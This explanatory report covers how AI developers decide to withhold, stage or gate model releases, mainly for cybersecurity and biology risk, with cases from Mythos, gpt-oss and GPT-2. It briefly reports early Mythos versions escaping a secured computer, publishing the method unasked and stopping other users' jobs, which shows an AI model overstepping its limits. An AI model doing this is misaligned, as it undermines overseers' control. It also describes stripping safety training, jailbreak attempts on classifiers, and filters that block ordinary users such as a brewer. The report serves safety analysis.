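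Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight small or cheap models only the faulty section of each program and some context. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, and one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Fort also tested six models on the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one recognised every time that the code was safe, and three reported a flaw every time. The models' success on the faulty code is therefore weak evidence that they understood it.

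*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, objects that Fort's models received a description of how the flaw worked. Semgrep gave five models the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability. It ran each model eight times on each flaw and got no fully correct answers. The models did better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a method between these two. The model divided the file into sections before separate agents examined each one. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw. Both models only partly identified flaws in FFmpeg, which processes video, and wolfSSL, which secures internet connections.

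The most careful of these tests is *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, by David and Gervais (2026) of University College London. They gave three models the right file for each of six flaws, and each model had three attempts per flaw. Only six of the 54 attempts identified the intended flaw, five of them by GPT-5.5. The models usually reported something else plausible in that file.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
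|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty section, with context | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models fully explained it |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No fully correct answer in 40 runs | No fully correct answer in 40 runs |
| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model divided into sections | 6 of 6 runs found it | 3 of 6 runs found it |
| David and Gervais | The whole file | 4 of 9 runs found it | No run found it |

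Opus 4.6 failed on OpenBSD in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but succeeded in all three of Vidoc's. Much of the difference probably comes from how the testers divided up the work. This supports Fort's main claim, that the system around a model matters as much as the model. It also means that a developer can't judge what attackers can do with a public model by asking it one simple question.

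The low score in the London study is weak evidence about the best open-weight models of 2026. The only open-weight model it tested, Kimi K2, found nothing but was almost a year old. The study also lists a "Claude Opus 4.7", but the identifier it gives belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. *Code-Augur* (2026), a paper about a research tool, reports a more recent result. Using the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, the tool found the wolfSSL flaw in two and a quarter hours for $1.39. But this is only one flaw, and Mythos Preview had already found it.

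In all four tests in the table, the testers also chose which file the model examined. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw would have to search thousands of files and sort through many false reports. Fort's company, Vidoc and Semgrep all sell tools for finding flaws, so they have an interest in showing that such tools are useful or necessary.

More importantly, none of the four tests had a model build and run a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who tested Mythos Preview at Anthropic, write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that what concerned them most was its ability to turn flaws into tools for an attack and combine those tools into a complete attack. Fort asked models to reason about how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got plausible answers, but he did not test whether their plans worked.

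The tests make it hard to defend withholding a model merely because it can find simple flaws. They are much weaker evidence against withholding a model that can find and exploit subtle flaws, because public models did worst at finding those and nobody tested whether they could exploit them.

### Open weights and OpenAI's worst-case test

How the other supplier offers its model also matters. Vidoc used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which run on their developers' servers, so OpenAI and Anthropic could intervene if an attacker did the same work. They could not do so if the models were open-weight. An open-weight release also makes the capability permanently available, so every later developer can correctly say that it already exists elsewhere.

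A developer's tests of a published model also do not cover the copies that users have altered, as Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They cite earlier work in which researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. Attackers can therefore cheaply remove the refusals that a developer sees when it tests its open-weight model with dangerous requests.

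Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

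According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework, either in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also wanted to know whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered version of gpt-oss did not reach the High capability threshold. Wallace and colleagues found that it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below that threshold. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of its biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models, and that their results contributed to the decision to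 release it.

This is much better evidence than a test of the unaltered model, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods and knowledge of its own model. But the test used 2025 methods, and the weights will still be available if someone finds a better way to train them.

The question about High capability tests a model against a fixed limit, while the question about other open models measures its marginal risk. A developer that asked only the second question could approve a very dangerous model as long as someone else had published one almost as dangerous.

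### The argument that others will release it anyway

Developers can use marginal risk to justify almost any release if they are sure that a competitor will go ahead. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and criminals will do $90 million of damage if any of them publishes its weights. Further releases will add no damage. Each company expects the other two to publish, so each correctly calculates that its own release adds no harm. All three publish, and the damage occurs even though they could have prevented it by all holding back.

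Each company has calculated correctly but has treated the others' decisions as fixed, although the others are deciding in the same way and may be watching what it does. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can be used to identify such coordination problems but not to solve them.

The standard can also fall gradually. Suppose every developer follows a rule that a new open-weight model may score at most three points higher than the best existing one on a 100-point test of dangerous ability. After ten releases, the best open-weight model could score 30 points higher without anyone breaking the rule. Developers could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one available on a fixed date, or by adding a limit that does not depend on competitors. OpenAI used its High threshold as such a limit when deciding whether to release gpt-oss.

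Developers who argue that a capability will be available anyway usually mean that it will be available later, and in the worked example a delay of four months was worth 2,800 flaw-months. The argument is strong when a comparable model is already public and weak when a developer only expects one to be released. A developer's own release may also shorten the delay, because competitors can learn from a published model or train on a hosted model's answers. In that case, the four-month figure depends partly on the developer's decision to release, and the developer should not treat it as fixed by the market.

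Competitors sometimes hold models back. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai evaluated the model's safety with vetted security partners and then released the weights. At 150 repairs a month, two weeks allows for about 75 repairs, so the direct benefit was probably small. But Z.ai would have had no reason to wait if it thought its choice made no difference.

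The best case for releasing a model despite these problems is that defenders need it too. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Fort similarly worries that restricting the best models would give one company control of an important means of defence.

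Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that Delangue's claim was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about the organisations they have in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to use the same day, so it may gain more from a release than it loses. A hospital with old equipment and a small IT department would repair flaws at a rate closer to the 50 a month in the table, and would still have most of them when attackers got the model.

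## Models withheld for what they can do: cybersecurity and biology

Before a developer can compare its model with competitors' models, it has to test what the model can do and predict what outsiders could do with it. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026 because of such a prediction about the model's hacking ability. It also tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but reached a different conclusion about that risk.

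### From test results to a release decision

To set a capability threshold, a developer describes a kind of attacker and a kind of harm and decides how much help from a model would be too much. Testers then look for evidence that the model can or cannot give that much help.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can significantly help a more capable group, such as a team with expert support, to produce a new weapon far more destructive than COVID-19.

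Nobody can test these abilities directly, because that would mean letting people make a weapon. Anthropic instead assessed Mythos Preview with automated tests, questioning by experts, and trials of how much the model helped people. For the questioning and the trials, it used a version without the usual refusals, because testers learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer.

The automated tests are the easiest to repeat, but strong models soon score too high for the tests to be informative. On virology questions that included images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, while human experts had averaged 0.221. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. But the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already scored 0.79 and 0.91. The 0.02 difference on the first task put the two models on opposite sides of the threshold, but it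 is a poor basis for treating them differently.

In expert red teaming, more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and immunologists, tried to get dangerous help from the model. They rated the help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. Anthropic had decided that a median rating of 2 would be a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. For CB-2, it looked for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

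The experts found that the model could do weeks of reading across several fields in one session. They also found that it tended to produce elaborate plans rather than simple ones, and that its guesses sounded as confident as its statements of established fact. Several thought it helped most with the subjects the user knew least about. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field.

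An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no weapons experience, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

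These groups were small, and the internet-only group had six people. In an earlier trial, ten people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the later group did with Opus 4.6. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. If an extra day can matter as much as a new model, the trial is too crude to detect small improvements. The trial also tests protocol writing, not laboratory work, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

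The leading developers define their thresholds differently, and they attach different consequences to them.

| Policy | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | If a model reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, third version (February 2026) | CB-1 and CB-2 | Not among the four risks that Anthropic assessed under the policy for Mythos Preview | Anthropic must address this publicly and assess the overall risk |
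| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High: gives novices meaningful help with a known weapon. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws by itself | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Gives people with limited resources enough help to add severe harm | Gives enough help with major attacks to add severe harm | A governance body must accept the safety case before general release |

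A developer can still release a model that has reached any of these thresholds if it believes its safeguards are good enough, so the decision often depends more on the safeguards than on the model. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which brings back the problem of companies using one another as an excuse.

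Anthropic's policy changed the most in 2026. Earlier versions required it to decide which level of safeguards each model needed, so a single test could settle whether a model was above or below a threshold. Anthropic still has to say which thresholds a model has crossed, but it now puts more weight on a written argument about the overall risk. One advantage is that Anthropic does not have to pretend a test is decisive when a model gets nearly everything right. But it is harder for outsiders to show that Anthropic has broken its own rule.

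### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview passed its 24-hour internal review, and Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Over the following weeks, the company observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions. During one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped everyone else's similar jobs too.

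Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it let staff use them. Its automated tests poorly imitated long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred. The one-day review was still worthwhile, but it could find only problems that its tests could produce. Anthropic changed the model's training and has not seen the final version behave as badly.

Meanwhile, scores on its security tests were much higher than before. In the table, an exploit is a working attack that uses a software flaw.

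| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve 35 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each | Solved every challenge every time |
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software from short descriptions | Succeeded in 83% of cases, against 67% for Opus 4.6 |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser into an exploit | Succeeded very reliably; Opus 4.6 had managed it twice in several hundred attempts |
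| Firefox 147, without the two most useful flaws | The same, with harder material | Made use of four different flaws, against one for Opus 4.6 |
| Simulated company network | Complete an attack that would take an expert more than ten hours | First model to finish |
| Simulated industrial network | Complete an attack on industrial systems | Failed |

The Firefox tests left out the protective layer that normally separates the browser from the rest of the computer. The company network had no active defenders. Outside testers also found that the model could not find a new way out of a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated computer environment). The results are therefore poor evidence that the model could break into a well-run bank, though they are better evidence about small companies with weak security, as the testers concluded.

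Anthropic was more concerned about what the model did with real software. With little human guidance, the model found flaws in major operating systems and browsers that their makers did not know about, and turned many of these flaws into working exploits.

According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the public learned of the model from a draft blog post that leaked because someone had misconfigured Anthropic's publishing system. The draft warned that such models could exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

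On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would release Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’*. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work, and Anthropic expected participants to look for flaws in their own systems, examine programs without seeing the source code, and carry out penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission.

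Anthropic's executives made this decision on their own judgement, as no threshold in the company's scaling policy required it. A model with the same abilities would probably have reached OpenAI's High threshold for hacking, which would have required the company to add safeguards before release but not to limit the release.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is an argument for leaving executives some discretion. If Anthropic had acted only on its written thresholds, it could have sold the model to anyone, because its policy did not make hacking a separate trigger. Anthropic could not easily have based a threshold on existing tests either, since the model solved every Cybench challenge. But executives with that discretion might also release a similar model in a year when sales were weaker.

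Anthropic reported that the roughly 50 initial partners had soon found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This figure counts every such flaw found, whether or not it had been fixed. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

### Why the biology results led to a different conclusion

Anthropic was not sure whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, so it applied the safeguards required at that threshold, including classifiers that block weapons-related exchanges in real time and controls on who could get an exemption. It judged the remaining risk to be very low but not negligible. It concluded that the model did not reach CB-2, because it could summarise published research but was weak at original science and at telling good plans from bad ones. Anthropic believed the risk from new weapons would have stayed low even with a general release.

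One reason for the difference is that Anthropic had run classifiers for biological weapons for some time, but was still developing classifiers strong enough to block hacking on a model like this. Another is that few biologists need help with the narrow set of weapons questions that Anthropic blocked, while security staff routinely write exploits to find out whether a suspected flaw is serious.

Anthropic's monitoring reflects this overlap. It sorts risky security requests into three groups:

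- prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm, which almost nobody needs for honest work;
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which have some honest purposes but could do serious harm;
- ordinary dual uses, such as looking for flaws, which are mostly harmless.

For the Glasswing partners, Anthropic monitored all three groups and blocked none, relying on its careful choice of partners. For models on general sale, it planned to block the first group and most of the second.

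In June Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain its narrow biology filters were enough. It was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with very risky research, and its newer models were better at practical laboratory problems. In one test, its models beat specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for this. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

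Anthropic responded by blocking far more, sending most biology and chemistry questions for its next public model to a weaker one. This affected many people who had nothing to do with weapons, such as a brewer with a question about yeast. Anthropic accepted this to release the model sooner and promised to narrow the filters later.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Mythos 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, but Anthropic now thought its safeguards were strong enough to sell the public a model with abilities it had withheld two months earlier.

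When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user gets a message about the switch. The classifiers also screen for distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own. Anthropic said the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had deliberately made them strict.

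Anthropic gave evidence that Fable was ready. In a test on hacking tasks, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress, although nobody tried to get around them. Outsiders who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and failed. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they do much damage.

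Anthropic has kept this arrangement, except for a few weeks in June when a US government order took both models offline. It released version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic says it began letting all users look for flaws in source code with Fable 5.1, but still restricted riskier work. The change makes sense because tests had shown that public models could already find some of the simpler flaws. It also moved the main restriction from finding flaws to exploiting them, where Anthropic's models seemed to have a larger lead.

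Anthropic needs the second version because a classifier can judge a request only from the conversation. Imagine 1,000 requests for an exploit, 980 from people testing their employers' systems and 20 from criminals. If they all use the same words, a classifier that stops the 20 also stops the 980. Identity checks can separate most of them. Even if the checks wrongly rejected 80 testers and admitted one criminal, 900 testers could do their work and 19 criminals would be refused.

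### How a user qualifies, and what Anthropic keeps

At first, Mythos 5 was available only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic planned to let other security organisations apply but had no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). With version 5.1, Anthropic opened a regular route to access through the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program.

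Security professionals who want fewer restrictions on Claude need a paid plan or a business account to apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The cheaper individual plans qualify, so freelance testers can apply as well as banks. They apply through an online portal, and Anthropic emails a decision or a request for more information. Since 6 October the program has offered three levels of access instead of one, covering Mythos 5.1 and the newer Opus and Sonnet models.

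A company's approval applies only in the workspaces to which the company assigns it, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. A bank with 12 security testers and 3,000 programmers can therefore limit the extra abilities to the testers.

Some work needs no approval, and some stays off limits to everyone.

| Access | Security work |
|---|---|
| Open to all users | Reviewing code for security, planning against threats, fixing known problems, finding flaws in one's own source code, sorting security alerts |
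| May need approval | Analysing malicious software, checking whether an exploit works |
| Blocked even after approval | Developing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay |

The first two rows come from guidance by Anthropic, and the last from a letter that Anthropic (2026) sent to a customer in September. According to the letter, approved users whose work is still blocked by the filters should check that the approval is attached to the right organisation. If it is, they can send Anthropic the details of the block for review.

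Biology has a separate scheme because vaccine researchers don't need to write exploits. When Anthropic first described the scheme, it planned to give a small number of life scientists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters but with the security filters still on. Separate schemes limit the damage if Anthropic approves the wrong person, and mean reviewers only have to understand one field at a time.

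Since June, Anthropic has also required users of Fable, Mythos and similar models to let it store all their traffic for 30 days, even when they reach the models through another company's cloud service. It uses the records to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests that might each look harmless. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

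This rule applies to the public version too, so people cannot avoid it by staying out of the vetted schemes. For its other models, Anthropic made record-keeping a condition of approval. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form from April 2026, excluded organisations with a zero-retention agreement, under which Anthropic stores none of their data. This was awkward for some of the people the scheme was meant to help, because a security firm may have promised its clients that nobody else will hold a list of their unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to a thief.

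OpenAI has a similar system called Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. Axios reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Liu, a user who enrolled in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes, describes them as alike in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

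OpenAI started earlier in biology, announcing a special access programme for life scientists when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It said it would lift only the refusals on dual-use biology, and would consider an applicant's safety and security controls as well as the intended work. Checking those controls is sensible, because a genuine researcher in a badly secured laboratory can still be a danger.

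Both companies have in effect gone back to asking who the users are, as OpenAI's reviewers asked app builders in 2020. They now ask only where the answer matters most, so far fewer people have to wait for a review. An identity check establishes who someone is when they apply, but it cannot guarantee what that person, or someone who steals the account, will do later, so the companies still monitor vetted users.

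### The pause of November 2026

By late November Anthropic had decided that its classifiers were not good enough for the models it wanted to release next. In an essay on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the pause had delayed some launches. Fable 5.2, released three weeks before the essay, stayed on sale.

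Amodei separately announced a six-week delay. Johnson presents it as a delay to a model's release, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and make the model follow people's intentions and values more reliably. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company could extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

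The third measure was to limit Anthropic's own staff's use of one frontier model while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. After the incidents of February and March, it had good reason to treat internal use as a kind of release.

Anthropic said it paused general release because its safeguards had not reached the standard that more capable models would need. This is unusual because developers usually base a capability decision on a particular model's test results, and Anthropic did not announce that any model had failed a test. Amodei did not say what the standard was, at least in the passage that Johnson quotes, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether the classifiers have met it when releases resume. A published pass mark would help, such as the minimum number of hours that the classifiers must withstand skilled attackers.

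The pause will also achieve less if a competitor releases an equally capable model during it. Amodei responds that a company can influence its competitors by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice.

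Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this often works but thinks the trade-off is bad. He argues that by staying among the leaders, Anthropic also encourages everyone else to build more powerful models faster, and he considers even its best safety practices badly inadequate. He adds that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. Both views could be right about this pause, since Anthropic may persuade others to test their classifiers more strictly while also speeding up the arrival of models that need them.

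### Marketing, computing power and who gets protected first

A company that says its product is too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful the product is. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had started trading less than a month earlier, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei mentions that the company's warnings have led to accusations of hype and of seeking regulation that would favour it.

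The rise in the share price shows that a warning need not hurt a developer financially, so the announcement alone is weak evidence that Anthropic was making a sacrifice. The rise does not establish a motive, though, because investors might have been reassured about security or simply pleased that the delay was short. The leaked draft from the spring does not establish one either, because Anthropic had written it for publication, even though it reached the public by accident.

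Outsiders could check some of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. Their attempts to reproduce the model's findings with public models suggest that it was unusual in finding subtle flaws and less so in finding simple ones. External testers also confirmed that it could complete a long simulated attack. Anthropic's warning could be true even if it was also good publicity. But when a developer withholds a model, fewer people can test its claims, and they need the developer's permission to do so.

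A less flattering explanation for the limited release is that Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to offer Mythos Preview to millions of people in April. It charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than twice what it later charged for Fable 5. A shortage of computing power also limited access to Fable 5, which Anthropic planned to remove from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore once it had enough computers.

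A shortage of computing capacity does not fully explain the limited release, though. If it did, Anthropic could have sold access to anyone willing to pay the high price, and it would not have given so much capacity away. It selected customers by the work they did and gave them and other participants up to $100 million in free use, which would pay for 800 billion tokens of output at the programme's prices.

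The capacity explanation fits the later models even less well. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, and answering a question about exploits takes no special hardware. Limited capacity can explain why a subscriber had to pay extra for Fable 5, but not why Fable 5 refused to write an exploit that Mythos 5 would write. It may have made the April decision easier without being the main reason for it, but Anthropic has published nothing that settles how much it mattered.

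The complaint about fairness is harder to answer. Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the first to get the model, though they already had some of the best security teams in the world. Security companies outside the programme had to compete with Cisco and Broadcom, which were in it. Anthropic also required the next 150 organisations to meet its security standards before getting access, which probably favoured those that needed the least help.

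Anthropic's defence is that these companies make the software that everyone else uses. A dental practice might run Windows, an open-source database and a booking system written by a local programmer. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw in Windows, or volunteers use it to repair the database, the practice benefits without knowing that the model exists. Giving the practice the model would achieve very little, because nobody there could use it.

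But the practice still has to install the updates before attackers learn from them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw, according to Axios. If criminals get a similar model, a business that updates its computers once a month will be exposed for weeks. Nobody in Project Glasswing is likely to look at the booking system.

Anthropic has since widened access. The local programmer could ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in the booking system without any approval, and could apply for more access on an ordinary paid plan. Large businesses with an enterprise plan can also use Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1. The larger companies therefore had a head start of several months, which was defensible for makers of operating systems, whose fixes reach so many people, but much less so for companies that mainly used the model to protect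 themselves.

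## Scale: why developers widen access in stages

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations because of what the model could do. Developers also limit early access to much less dangerous products, because so many people will eventually use them. Scale was the third of Google's 2018 factors. Even a very rare harm will happen often if enough people use the product, and wide use can change how institutions work even when each use is harmless.

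### The arithmetic of rare harms

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. If one in a million of them got a seriously harmful answer each week, such as a wrong dose of a medicine that they then took, 1,200 people a week would be harmed. That number can rise even if the model doesn't change. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News, so the same rate would have harmed 900 people a week then.

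Suppose the developer first tries the product on 5,000 people for a week, and none of them is harmed. If each person's chance of harm is *p*, the chance that nobody is harmed is (1 − *p*)^5,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than that. At 1.2 billion users, a rate of 0.06% would mean that 720,000 people are harmed every week. That is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero.

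The calculation assumes that pilot users are a random sample of eventual users, that both groups use the product in the same way, that harm to one person does not affect another's chances of harm, and that the developer hears about every case. Pilots often violate the first and last assumptions. People who get early access tend to be enthusiasts who know the product's faults, and few are fraudsters or unhappy 14-year-olds. People who are harmed may never report it. The real limit is therefore probably higher than 720,000.

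| True rate of harm each week | Chance that a one-week pilot of 5,000 includes a case | People harmed each week at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1,200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 120,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 1,200 |

A developer that runs a small pilot will find the common problems and usually miss the rare ones. To show with 95% confidence that a harm affects no more than one in a million users, it would need about 3 million users and no cases of that harm among them.

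Intermediate stages can reveal harms that the pilot would probably miss, such as the one that affects one user in 100,000. If the developer next admits 500,000 people, it should expect about five cases in the first week. If it notices them and stops, five people have been harmed instead of 12,000. This requires the developer to spot five cases among half a million users and be willing to stop.

### Harmless uses that add up

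OpenAI wrote in its 2022 account of lessons from GPT-3 that fully automated copywriting can be good for the people who produce content but bad for the information ecosystem. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, lists "societal disruption" as a kind of failure separate from human misuse and from AI that acts against people's intentions. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks the distinction between use and misuse will become increasingly misleading, because much of what people want to do has bad side effects at a large enough scale. He also urges extreme caution about banning such uses.

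OpenAI's advertisement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a small example involving Dots, assistants that keep working on a user's behalf between conversations. A Dot might find that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, start a refund request. Nobody has done anything wrong, but a shop can afford to promise price matching partly because most customers never look at the price again. If 50 million customers had software that always looked, some shops would probably drop the promise, even for people who had never used AI.

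OpenAI could not detect this in a pilot of 5,000, however carefully it watched, because the shops would not notice so few requests. Staging helps here only by slowing the change, which gives shops, schools and courts more time to adjust.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, measured by the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). It was worried that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the rest over nine months.

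| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

OpenAI released larger versions of the model over time instead of gradually giving more people access. Anyone could download each version as soon as it came out, so OpenAI could then decide only whether to publish the next one.

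Four research groups studied the model in the meantime. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text it produced, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the output of fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's standard agreement required research partners to send an update every four weeks and a copy of any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. It noted that every agreement took detailed negotiation, and suggested vetting researchers once for several models.

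Between releases, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found no direct misuse. Some people discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The staff admitted that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe, and said that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The monitoring was therefore good evidence about amateurs but not about the attackers with the most resources.

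The comparisons between sizes were more informative. At Cornell, Kreps and McCain picked the most readable fake news stories from each version and asked people to judge them. Readers found the 355-million version's stories credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real New York Times articles. A follow-up that didn't use hand-picked stories also found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. By the autumn, OpenAI had some reason to think that its last release would add less to the credibility of fake news than the one before.

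Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect. When half the samples were written by people, OpenAI's first detector was right about 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest. The November detector reached about 95% for the largest, but it would still raise many false alarms on a busy website. If 1,000 of a million daily posts came from GPT-2 and the rest from people, and the detector misjudged about 5% of each kind, it would catch 950 of the GPT-2 posts and wrongly flag almost 50,000 posts by people.

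Some researchers thought OpenAI should have released more, sooner. The developers of GROVER, a similar model that writes fake news, found that its largest version could recognise text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy, and argued that publishing such generators helps defenders. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that a release has benefits but replied that it also enables misuse. Their own best detector used a model that does not generate text, which weakens the claim that defenders need the generator.

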